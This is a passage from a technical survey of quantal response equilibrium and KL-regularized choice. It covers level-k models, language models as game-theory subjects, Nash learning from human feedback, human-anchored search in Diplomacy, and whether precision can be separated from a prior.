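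Level-k models drop the assumption that players predict each other correctly. A level-1 player best-responds to someone who picks at random, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the more competitive pricing treatment, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 would charge 90, 89 and 88. The average price was 88 in the first round, then fell as subjects learned that others were undercutting them. Level-k suits games people are playing for the first time, and QRE suits games they have had time to learn.

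Quantal level-k combines quantal response with level-k reasoning, so players respond noisily to an opponent who reasons less deeply than they do. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) compared this model with QRE, level-k and a related model on ten published data sets. They fitted the models to some of the data and tested them on the rest, and quantal level-k generally predicted best. This supports noisy response to payoffs but counts against the equilibrium assumption, at least for games that people play only once.

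*M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2021) also drops the logit curve. It assumes only that players choose an option more often when they expect a higher payoff from it. Their beliefs can be wrong, as long as they rank the options by payoff in the same order as correct beliefs would. The theory has no λ to estimate, and it predicts a set of possible outcomes instead of a single point. This makes it less vulnerable to a misspecified curve, but it cannot predict how much more often people will choose the better option.

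Zhu, Peterson, Enke and Griffiths (2025), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected more than 90,000 human decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated games. A neural network predicted these decisions better than the leading behavioral theories did. They then built an interpretable model to find out what the network had learned. In that model, people's ability to respond well to payoffs and to reason about others depends on how complex the game is, which a single λ for all games does not account for.

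### Language models as subjects

Researchers have begun to fit the same models to the choices of language models. Jia and coauthors (2025) estimated a version of QRE for 22 language models in 13 games. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compares QRE with quantal level-k and with a simpler model of noisy responses to fixed beliefs about the opponent. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) proposes an equilibrium concept for games between people and AI systems, and its data include one-shot decisions by language models.

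Whether beliefs are fixed or in equilibrium makes a large difference in an experiment from *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), which gave six models a version of asymmetric matching pennies. Row's prize for matching on Top (the equivalent of Up) was two, four or eight times a base amount, and every other prize was one or two times that amount. At eight times the base, the Nash prediction is that Row chooses Top 50% of the time. The models chose it in 95 to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned before answering, and people had chosen it 96% of the time in an earlier experiment with the same payoff ratios.

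The models resemble people here, but QRE describes neither. If both players are risk-neutral and share one λ, no value of λ brings the equilibrium probability of Top above about 85%. A higher λ makes Row respond more strongly to the large prize, but it also makes Column avoid Left, which removes the reason to choose Top. A player who assumes that Column picks each side half the time would choose Top 96% of the time at a λ of 1.06 per base prize. The high rate is therefore consistent with noisy choice, but not with players who correctly anticipate each other.

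Foster's replies also show why an average over many answers can mislead. When the large prize was only twice the base, the game was symmetric, so QRE predicts 50% for every λ, and the models' pooled choices were 50%. But Google's Gemma 4 picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, and the average was 50% only because Foster varied the order. With the larger prizes, Gemma gave the same answer all 40 times for 65 of 72 versions of the prompt. A λ fitted to the pooled shares would therefore reflect the mix of prompts more than any randomness in the model.

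The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In every reply that Foster read from Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. When Foster asked the models to choose between two letters with stated unequal probabilities, most picked the more likely letter every time or almost every time. With access to a random number generator, all six came close to the stated probabilities. So near-certain choices don't imply that a model estimates a large difference in payoffs.

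Multiplying all prizes by ten changed no model's average choice by more than 4.4 percentage points. Under the logit rule with fixed λ and beliefs, an option chosen 60% of the time would then have been chosen 98% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the Caltech experiments, because many of the models' answers could not become sharper and the dollar amounts were hypothetical. But it does not support the idea that λ per dollar is a stable property of a language model.

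*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) estimated λ for several models in two games. In the first, each player privately received a number from 1 to 6, claimed a number at least that high, and decided which of the opponent's claims to challenge. The estimates ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. In the second, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the estimates were practically zero.

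A λ of zero normally means random choice, but these models cooperated about 90% of the time. The payoff formula used in the estimation usually gave defecting the higher payoff, and when λ is zero or above, the logit rule cannot make the lower-payoff option more likely. Zero was therefore the value that best fit consistent cooperation. The estimate reflects a mismatch between the assumed payoffs and whatever led the models to cooperate.

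The bluffing estimates have problems too. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as any version of QRE, so λ did not improve the predictions. The payoff formula came from an earlier description of the game and did not match the payoffs the models faced. Bluffing could also depend on wording. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same incentives without the original story, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate in games against itself rose from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%.

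Their paper corrects an earlier version, in which some models had used up their token limit before answering and the software had silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. The earlier estimate of λ = 1.10 for Kimi K2 in the prisoner's dilemma therefore described mostly the software's default. Such an error can't be detected from a fitted λ alone, because the logit rule can be fitted to fixed moves as easily as to a model's choices.

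### What an estimate of λ at a given temperature measures

A language model has a temperature setting, which controls how randomly it samples each token. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, tested whether this setting behaves like the temperature in the logit rule. They told GPT-4o-mini how many red and blue balls two boxes contained, how likely each box was to be selected, and the color of a ball drawn from the selected box. The model wrote out its reasoning and then named a box. They ran 400 such scenarios 20 times each at three sampling temperatures.

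They gave a correct answer a payoff of 1 and a wrong one a payoff of −1, then estimated λ, which measures how strongly the model's choices followed the true probabilities. At a sampling temperature of 0, the model always chose the more probable answer, so λ was infinite. It was 13.25 at a temperature of 0.5 and 8.93 at a temperature of 1. If one box has a 60% probability of being the right one, these estimates imply that the model names it 99.5% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 97% of the time at a temperature of 1.

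Huang and colleagues point out that if the model's scores for the two answers are proportional to their payoffs, λ should be inversely proportional to the sampling temperature. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 should then double λ, to about 17.9. The estimate rose by only half, but the standard errors in the paper's appendix work out to about 5.1 at temperature 0.5 and 2.7 at temperature 1. The data are therefore consistent with both doubling and no change.

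One reason to doubt exact proportionality is that the model wrote its calculations before answering, so the sampling temperature affected every token of the reasoning as well as the final letter. An arithmetic error can lead to a confident wrong answer. The estimate therefore combines the sampler's randomness, the reliability of the model's arithmetic and the strength of its preference for the answer it worked out.

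The prompt also never mentioned payoffs. The researchers added them afterward, so the experiment cannot show how the model would respond to higher stakes. It measures how reliably GPT-4o-mini names the more likely box, expressed on the scale of the logit rule. This measure is useful for predicting the model's answers to similar puzzles at the same setting, but it does not estimate the β used to train the model.

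### Whether λ carries over between tasks

Precision has carried over best between similar tasks. The λ that predicted prices in the Capra experiment came from a different game, but the subjects came from the same pool and the researchers matched them in the same way. In the 2002 study of safe and risky options, Goeree and colleagues also had their subjects choose between lotteries with the same amounts of money as in the game. The noise and risk aversion estimated from those choices closely predicted play in the game.

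The noise estimate has carried over badly when the payoffs or procedures changed. The same study estimated risk aversion and noise for each of three sets of matching pennies experiments. Risk aversion was almost identical, at 0.42, 0.44 and 0.43. The temperature 1/λ was 0.010, 0.150 and 0.042, a fifteenfold range, even though the researchers had tried to put the payoffs on a comparable scale. They suspect that remaining differences in scale, subjects and procedures were responsible.

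Part of the problem is that λ depends on the payoff units, which can be fixed by reporting it together with the typical payoff difference. But Games A and C used the same units and similar students, and λ still fell by almost two thirds when the payoffs rose fourfold. Using an old estimate at new stakes therefore requires an assumption about how precision changes with the stakes. Reusing an estimate for a language model also requires keeping the prompt wording and sampling temperature the same. Even then, for the five models with usable estimates in both of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's games, λ was at least 0.53 in one game and practically zero in the other.

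## Games between players anchored to a reference policy

A language model trained against a fixed reward model is a single quantal responder. Its reward for an answer does not depend on what anyone else does, so there is no equilibrium to solve for. In other settings the reward also depends on another policy, for example when a judge compares the model's answer with a rival's. The model's best policy then depends on the rival's policy, which may itself be a response to the model's.

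Suppose each player i pays $\beta_i$ per nat of divergence from a reference policy of its own. Let $Q_i(a)$ be the average payoff of action a against the other players' current policies. With those policies held fixed, player i faces the same problem as before, with $Q_i$ in place of the reward, so the best response is

$$\pi_i(a)\propto \pi_{ref,i}(a)\,e^{Q_i(a)/\beta_i}.$$

In a Nash equilibrium of the penalized game, this holds for every player at once, so the equilibrium is a QRE with priors. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that it is the ordinary logit QRE if every reference is uniform.

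The priors can change the predictions a great deal. In Ochs's matching pennies game, QRE with λ = 1.85 gave 62% for Up and 38% for Left. Suppose the priors are instead the Nash probabilities, 50% for Up and 20% for Left. At those probabilities, each player's two options earn the same, so the exponential factors cancel and neither player moves away from the prior, whatever the value of λ. The own-payoff effect, which was QRE's main success in that game, therefore depends on assuming uniform priors.

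### Learning from pairwise preferences

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Munos, Valko and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes two answers and estimates $P(y\succ y')$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Two policies then play a game in which each one's payoff is the probability that its answer wins. With a KL penalty on both sides, the first policy π maximizes, and the second policy π′ minimizes,

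$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})+\beta D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{ref}).$$

Hold the second policy at its equilibrium value π*. Its penalty is then a constant, and the first policy faces a KL-regularized problem in which the reward for y is $P(y\succ\pi^*)$, the average win rate of y against answers drawn from π*. The game is symmetric, so both sides use the same policy:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

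*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this policy as the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) of the penalized game, though it is a plain QRE only when the reference is uniform. Unlike learned rewards, which have no built-in limit, win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

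The game matters most when preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people and three answers. One person ranks the answers 1, 2, 3, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 3, 1, 2. Each person is consistent, but two of the three people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer answer 2 to answer 3, and two prefer answer 3 to answer 1. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives all three answers the same reward, so a policy trained on that reward stays at the reference for every β, while the policy in the preference game moves away from it. The table uses the reference from the earlier three-answer example.

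| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Equilibrium at β = 1 | 61.8% | 27.6% | 10.6% |
| Equilibrium at β = 0.1 | 60.3% | 17.4% | 22.3% |
| Equilibrium at β = 0.02 | 38.8% | 26.6% | 34.6% |
| Nash equilibrium without a penalty | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

As β falls, answer 2 first becomes rarer because it usually loses to answer 1, which is common. Answer 3 spreads because it beats answer 1, and answer 2 then recovers because it beats answer 3. This recovery could not happen with a single responder and a fixed reward. There, an answer may gain probability at first, but once it starts losing probability it cannot regain it, because its probability grows with λ only while its reward is above the policy's average reward, and that average never falls as λ rises.

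Training against a fixed opponent reduces the game to the single-responder problem. If the opponent always answers from the reference policy, each answer has a fixed win rate, which works as an ordinary reward. At β = 0.02, the best policy would then give answer 1 in 72% of cases, answer 3 in 28% and answer 2 almost never. An opponent that always gives answer 3 would beat this policy in 62% of comparisons, but the equilibrium policy in only 52%.

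### Why there is only one equilibrium

Suppose two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, both satisfy the equilibrium formula. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_2(y)}=P(y\succ\pi_1)-P(y\succ\pi_2)+\text{constant}.$$

Multiply both sides by $\pi_1(y)-\pi_2(y)$ and add up over all answers. The constant disappears, and the left side becomes β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the policies. The right side is

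$$P(\pi_1\succ\pi_1)-P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)-P(\pi_2\succ\pi_1)+P(\pi_2\succ\pi_2)=\tfrac12-1+\tfrac12=0.$$

Both divergences must therefore be zero, so the policies are the same. Munos and colleagues use the same cancellation in a more general proof that also covers equilibria in which the two sides might differ.

The cancellation works because one player's gain is the other's loss. Two players might instead each get 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. With uniform references and β = 0.25, this penalized game has three equilibria, in which both players choose left 98%, 50% or 2% of the time. Each player's objective still has a single peak, but its location depends on the other player's policy.

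Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) overlook this distinction in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train one model to insert errors into steps of mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. Both models' objectives include a KL penalty, and the payoffs do not add up to a constant. The proof that an equilibrium exists is standard, but they infer uniqueness from each player's objective being strictly concave in its own policy, which the road example shows is not enough. Their game may still have a single equilibrium, and the practical result does not depend on uniqueness. The trained detector raised the accuracy of the models it supervised by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest comparable detector.

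### Is the equilibrium a better target?

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than a reward does. They describe a population with three almost equally common types of people, whose combined preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the mix of types makes a reward-maximizing policy switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the Nash equilibrium stays close to one third for each answer. But the reward-maximizing policy in this example has no KL penalty. With one, it would also change gradually, because a tiny difference in reward would barely move it from the reference.

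Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, make a stronger case for the preference game. They assume that people's utilities differ and that each person compares answers by the logit rule with precision λ. They then examine how far a method can fall short of the highest average utility available within the same KL limit. For utilities between 0 and 1 and large λ, the preference game achieves at least about 2/λ of that maximum, or a fifth at λ = 10, whatever the reference policy. Reward-based training can do exponentially worse as λ grows. These worst-case results give little indication of the typical gap, but they show that the preference game's advantage does not disappear under a KL penalty.

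The experimental evidence is more limited. Munos and colleagues trained summarization models against opponents that blended the current policy with the reference. Models trained with a reference weight of 0.125 to 0.375 did best in comparisons judged by another language model, PaLM 2 Large, beating models trained by pure self-play or against the reference alone. They caution that a fair comparison with reward-based training is difficult because the two methods rely on different learned models.

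### Anchors learned from human play

The most direct tests of anchored choice on human data come from board games. Jacob and colleagues trained a network to imitate human moves and used it as the reference, or anchor. They then added a search that looks ahead and estimates how good each move is. Their method for games with simultaneous moves, called piKL, has every player maximize expected payoff minus β times the KL divergence from the anchor. (They write the coefficient as λ.)

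The chess and Go experiments used a standard tree search, which other researchers had shown to behave approximately like a penalized optimization. A moderate amount of search improved predictions of human moves. For chess players rated 1900 to 1999, the imitation network alone predicted the move 53.2% of the time. With search, accuracy rose to 54.3% at the best setting and fell to 52.4% when the anchor was weakest. For players rated 1100 to 1199, the best setting kept the search closer to the anchor and added only 0.2 percentage points. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. At some settings that improved prediction, the search also won more than 90% of games against the imitation network.

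These gains are small but much larger than the standard error of about 0.1 points, and stronger players seem to respond more to payoffs, as a higher precision would imply. However, the tree search penalizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the policy to the anchor, which does not produce an exponential formula. The results therefore support anchored choice more than they support the logit rule specifically.

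Diplomacy is a closer match to the theory. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers and write their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk but still need to cooperate. On each turn, piKL took up to 30 likely actions per player from the imitation network, estimated the payoffs with a second network trained on human games, and computed an approximate equilibrium of the penalized game. Jacob and colleagues tested piKL's predictions on 226 human games and its strength in 700 games per setting against six copies of the imitation network.

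At β = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much weaker anchor (β = 0.001), it scored about 5% higher and predicted orders about 6% more accurately than search without an anchor. Agents trained by self-play without a penalty predicted human orders much less accurately. One trained without human data got 29.1% of orders right, and another that started from human data got 37.8%.

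Adding payoffs did not clearly improve prediction over imitation alone, although it did in chess and Go. The fitted β is also a flawed measure of human precision, because it depends on the quality of the imitation network as well as on the players. The anchor is a model of what people chose, so it already includes their responses to payoffs. The search adds only what the network missed, and a better network might leave less to add.

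### One anchor, many kinds of player

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended piKL by giving players different values of β. The higher a player's β, the more the player sticks to common human moves instead of playing for payoff. During play, the paper's agent, Diplodocus, modeled each player's β as equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, but after the first turn it chose its own moves with β = 0.0001. It therefore responded to noisy players while being less noisy than most of them. In its model, the other players did not know that it used this low value, so the result is not an equilibrium in which all players predict one another correctly.

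The researchers also used the penalty throughout self-play training, with the human anchor fixed. They then entered two versions of the program in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. If all seven players were equally skilled, each would average a score of 14.3%.

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
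|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (trained with β of 0.01 and 0.1) | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low (trained with β of 0.0001 and 0.1) | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot (best response to human imitation) | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA (self-play without human data) | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins are standard errors, and Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between the anchored agents and DORA is much larger, and tests suggest why. Agents without an anchor moved away from human play during training, even when they started from a network that imitated people. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting human moves well.

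The road example shows why an anchor helps when players need to cooperate. With uniform references, the players could settle on either side. If both references give left an 80% chance, still with β = 0.25, the only equilibrium has both players choosing left more than 99% of the time. The anchor selects the convention people already use, and the payoffs make players follow it more reliably. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to Hanabi, a cooperative card game. It varies the coefficient to model different skill levels and always uses the same human anchor, to keep the policy from drifting from human conventions.

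### How to compute the equilibrium

The equilibrium formula has π* on both sides, so training has to find the equilibrium step by step. Repeatedly switching to the full response can overshoot, as in Ochs's game at λ = 3.31, and also fails in the cyclic example at β = 0.02.

Magnetic mirror descent, introduced by Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, takes smaller steps. It penalizes divergence from the previous policy as well as from the reference, which they call the magnet. If η is the step size and $Q_t$ contains the current payoffs, the update can be written as

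$$\pi_{t+1}\propto \pi_t^{\,1-s}\left(\pi_{ref}\,e^{Q_t/\beta}\right)^{s},\qquad s=\frac{\beta\eta}{1+\beta\eta}.$$

The expression in parentheses is the full quantal response, so each update moves a fraction s of the way toward it in log probability.

In two-player zero-sum games, Sokota and colleagues prove that the policies converge to the penalized equilibrium if the step size η is small enough. The bound on the remaining divergence shrinks by a factor of 1 + βη at each step. The largest η the proof allows is proportional to β, so when β is small, halving β roughly quadruples the number of steps needed to guarantee the same accuracy. Without the penalty, the policy can circle the equilibrium forever. The average of all past policies still converges, but using it would mean storing many copies of a language model.

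Recent work on self-play alignment tries to speed up this process or relax its conditions. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) makes two successive updates for each change of policy and proves similarly fast convergence, but only for policies that store a separate score for each answer. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that plain self-play may need a strong penalty to converge, and avoids this need by solving a series of games with an additional, temporary penalty. *RSPO* (2025) extends the convergence result to other ways of measuring distance from the reference. All three methods leave the reference in place, so they change only how training reaches the penalized equilibrium.

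### Moving the anchor

With a fixed reference, the policy generally does not reach the original game's Nash equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026) points out that this leaves it exploitable, meaning a well-chosen opponent can beat it. Weakening the penalty does not always make it less exploitable. In the cyclic example, an opponent that always gives answer 3 beats the reference 55% of the time and beats the regularized equilibrium 57% of the time at β = 0.1. The opponent's advantage shrinks only at lower values of β.

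Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, move the reference instead. They solve the penalized game, make its equilibrium the new reference, and repeat. They prove that each round brings the policy closer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and that the sequence converges to one. In the cyclic example with β = 0.1, the first round gives 60%, 17% and 22%, and the second gives 45%, 17% and 38%. After ten rounds, all three probabilities are within two percentage points of one third. The starting reference affects the intermediate policies but, when the original game has only one equilibrium, not the limit. The policy stays at the limit because no answer earns more than another there, which is also why players in Ochs's game stay at a Nash reference.

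Wang and colleagues tested the method on the language model Gemma-2B, using prompts about safety. GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers above the starting model's in 52% of comparisons after one round, 70% after two and 80% after three. Keeping the reference fixed gave worse results. But a fixed reference with a lower β would also have let the policy move further, so this comparison does not show that moving the reference is better than weakening the penalty.

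The proof also assumes that each penalized game is solved, at least approximately, before the reference changes. In practice, the researchers changed the reference after a fixed number of steps, because it is hard to tell when a language model has reached equilibrium. *NashDreamer* states that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent with a changing magnet, apparently overlooking this proof. Sokota and colleagues found that both a changing magnet and a gradually weakening penalty approached Nash equilibria in small games such as simplified poker.

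Whether the original game's equilibrium is the right target depends on why the reference was included. Wang and colleagues treat the penalty as a distortion of people's true preferences. Munos and colleagues include it because the learned model may be inaccurate far from the reference, as in reward-based training, and because developers may want to stay near a policy they know to be safe. A moving reference gradually removes both protections. In Diplomacy and Hanabi, it would also lose the human conventions the reference was meant to preserve.

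## Telling temperature apart from the prior

In the Diplomacy experiments, the β that best predicted human orders depended partly on the imitation network used as the anchor. Most economists who estimate λ avoid this complication by assuming that all options have equal prior weight. Without that assumption, an option that someone rarely picks may have a low payoff or just a low prior. Whether an observer can tell the difference is a question of identification. A parameter is identified if choice data with no sampling error would determine it uniquely.

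### What choices alone leave open

Suppose we multiply every reward and β by the same positive number c. The weight of each answer stays the same:

$$\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{c\,r(y)/(c\beta)}=\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

We can therefore infer only the ratio r/β from choices. If someone cared twice as much about every outcome but was also twice as noisy, their choice probabilities would be the same. The unit of reward has to come from outside the choice data. Experimenters set it by paying in money and assuming that utility is proportional to money, and developers set it by choosing the reward. When the rewards are unknown, the researcher must adopt a convention, such as the precision of 1 in the Bradley-Terry model.

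A free prior causes a worse problem. Let p be any choice distribution that gives every option a positive probability, and pick any rewards r and any positive β. Now define the prior

$$q(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')\,e^{-r(y')/\beta}}.$$

Let p(y) be the observed choice frequencies, and let the reference q(y) be proportional to $p(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}$. The KL-regularized optimum is proportional to $q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so the exponentials cancel and normalizing gives p(y). The model therefore fits p exactly, whatever r and β are. Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. The choice frequencies of n options contain n − 1 independent numbers, and a free prior also has n − 1, so the prior alone can fit the data and no information remains to identify β or the rewards.

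The same choice probabilities can even fit opposite preferences if the prior is different. In the earlier three-answer example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with a reference of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 gave probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 at β = 1. A chooser with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would produce the same probabilities from a prior of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. Likewise, for the language models that cooperated 90% of the time in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's prisoner's dilemma, the estimate of λ without a prior was practically zero. Any λ would fit those models given a prior that favored cooperation strongly enough.

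Priors are one case of a more general difficulty in learning both a person's reward and the way the person acts on it from the same behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that favors the simplest overall combination of the two. With a free prior, one such solution is to set every reward to zero and let the prior equal the observed frequencies.

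### Unrestricted shocks and the reply

Economists have had a similar argument about quantal response equilibrium (QRE). As explained earlier, the logit rule can come from hidden payoffs, which this literature calls shocks. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that QRE can fit any behavior that gives every option a positive probability, in any finite game, if the shocks are independent but can have different distributions, or if they share a distribution but can depend on one another. Both results still require every shock to average zero, and both also cover a single person choosing alone.

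*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives simple constructions for two options. Suppose option A pays 1, option B pays 2, and someone picks A, the worse option, 80% of the time. Let B's shock always be 0, and let A's shock be 2 with probability 80% and −8 with probability 20%. A's shock averages zero, and A has the higher payoff plus shock exactly 80% of the time. The shocks are independent but have different distributions.

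A can also win 80% of the time when both shocks have the same distribution. In this example, B's shock is drawn uniformly between −5 and 5, and A's shock is B's plus 2, minus 10 if the result is above 5. Both shocks are then uniform over the same range, but A's is 2 higher than B's 80% of the time and 8 lower the rest of the time.

A free prior achieves the same fit more directly, by adding β ln π_ref(y) to each option's hidden payoff. This shifts the hidden payoff's mean, which the zero-mean requirement forbids. Goeree and colleagues point out that without this requirement, fitting any split between two options would be trivial. The free-prior result is such a trivial case, though it keeps the Gumbel distribution. Haile and colleagues needed more elaborate distributions of hidden payoffs because they did not allow shifted means.

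Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit in one game, however many times people play it, is weak evidence for QRE unless the researcher restricts the shocks in advance. They do not conclude that QRE is wrong. If the payoffs are also unknown, researchers can learn nothing about them from behavior in one game. Haile and colleagues suggest simulating the full range of outcomes a model allows in a particular game before giving much weight to its fit.

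Goeree, Holt and Palfrey reply that reasonable restrictions restore testable predictions. It is enough for the shocks to be independent and identically distributed, or to meet the weaker condition of interchangeability, which means that swapping the shocks of any two options leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Under either condition, players choose better options more often, whatever the exact shape of the response curve.

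Their example is a matching pennies game in which Row wins 9 for Up-Left and 1 for Down-Right and loses 1 otherwise, while Column wins or loses 1. If players must choose better options more often, Row has to play Up at least half the time and Column has to play Left between one sixth and one half of the time. Only a sixth of all possible pairs of probabilities meet both conditions, even if the two players differ in precision. If they also follow the logit rule with the same λ, the possible pairs form a curve. But if each player can have any prior, every pair of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. This follows from computing each option's average payoff from the observed play and applying the free-prior formula to each player separately.

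In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues dismiss the critique as irrelevant in practice, because researchers who use QRE assume independent and identically distributed shocks anyway. They explain that with two options, such shocks restrict every response curve to give each option a probability of one half when the payoffs are equal.

A non-uniform prior moves that point. When rewards are equal, the odds are the prior odds, which could be anything. The shocks are still independent and Gumbel, but they are centered on different values, so they are no longer identically distributed. The reply therefore works for QRE as economists normally use it, but not for a model with a free prior.

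Unequal variances would also violate the assumption of identical shocks. In their 2005 paper, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey consider options that pay 1, 2 and 3, with normally distributed shocks whose variances are 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The option that pays 1 is then chosen 26% of the time (not about half, as the paper states), and the option that pays 2 is almost never chosen. They knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this. Whether identical shocks are a reasonable assumption depends on the setting. In a laboratory game with neutral labels such as Up and Down, it is plausible that players favor neither option from the start. Language models often do favor some options from the start. For example, Foster found that Gemma 4 always picked the first-listed action in a symmetric game.

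### An 80/20 split

With two options, the whole problem fits in one equation. If option 1's reward is higher by d and p is its probability of being chosen,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{\pi_{ref}(1)}{\pi_{ref}(2)}+\frac{d}{\beta}.$$

Suppose d = 1 and a chooser takes option 1 80% of the time. The left side of the equation is then ln 4, or 1.39, but both β and the prior are unknown. If the prior is even, β must be 0.72. A prior of 2:1 in favor of option 1 accounts for half of the 1.39, so β must be twice as large, at 1.44. A prior of 4:1 accounts for all of it, which would mean the chooser doesn't respond to reward at all.

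The three explanations differ in what they predict when the rewards change. The table shows the predicted probability of option 1.

| Prior odds | β | Gap doubles to 2 | Rewards become equal | Rewards swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.72 | 94% | 50% | 20% |
| 2:1 | 1.44 | 89% | 67% | 50% |
| 4:1 | Infinite | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Varying the reward while the prior and β stay fixed therefore identifies both. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the log odds at gaps $d_1$ and $d_2$, then

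$$\frac{1}{\beta}=\frac{L_1-L_2}{d_1-d_2},$$

and either observation then gives the prior odds. A third gap tests the formula. If the shares are 80% and 89% at gaps of 1 and 2, the odds have doubled from 4 to 8, so they should double again to 16 at a gap of 3, for a share of 94%.

Some changes in reward distinguish the explanations better than others. With 100 choices, a share near 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so doubling the reward gap barely separates the first two explanations, while swapping the rewards separates their predictions by 30 points.

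Swapping the rewards also requires weaker assumptions than doubling the gap. Doubling identifies β only if precision does not change with the stakes, but the Caltech payoff-scaling experiments suggest that people's precision falls as payoffs rise. If β doubled along with the gap, a chooser with an even prior would stay at 80% and look the same as someone with a 4:1 prior who ignored rewards. A swap avoids this problem because it leaves the size of the gap unchanged. It also does not require the exponential form, since the chooser would move to 20% under any rule that treats the two options alike, logit or not.

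Offering different menus does not help separate the prior from the temperature, because an option's weight, $\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, is the same on every menu. Choices from all possible menus would reveal these weights up to a common factor, but not how much of each weight comes from the prior. Changing the menu can still test independence of irrelevant alternatives, and therefore the form of the model.

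A fixed prior and a fixed β are a special case of what Haile and colleagues call invariance, meaning that the distribution of shocks does not depend on the payoffs. They derive a test for it that does not require the logit formula. If we rank the options by how much their payoffs rose, the probability of choosing the top option must not fall, and neither must the combined probability of the top two, the top three and so on.

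In the three-answer example at β = 1, suppose the rewards change from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 2 and 2.5. The probability of answer 3 falls from 0.34 to 0.30 even though its reward rose, because the reward of answer 2 rose more. But the probability of answer 2 rises from 0.38 to 0.55, and the combined probability of answers 2 and 3 rises from 0.72 to 0.85, as the test requires. An observer could run this test without knowing the chooser's prior or temperature. A failure would show that at least one of the model's assumptions was wrong, possibly because the prior had changed.

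### When the prior moves with the payoffs

Under rational inattention, the prior has to equal the person's average choice probability, so it changes when payoffs change. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, shows how to estimate the cost of information despite this dependence.

In Wang's main example, a worker on an online platform decides whether to accept a task. The worker can see the wage but does not know how hard the task will be, and learning this lowers the worker's utility by β per nat of information. The prior is the share of workers who accept at a given wage, which the researcher can observe.

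Wang then uses two kinds of variation. Wages change the payoff, while the clarity of the task description changes the cost of information. For each level of clarity, the share of workers who accept at each wage can be treated as a distribution of reservation wages, the lowest wages at which workers would accept. If information is free, these reservation wages vary only because workers' tastes vary. Costly information narrows the distribution. Wang fixes the variance of tastes at 1, which settles the problem of scale, and derives

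$$\delta^2V+2\delta\beta C=1.$$

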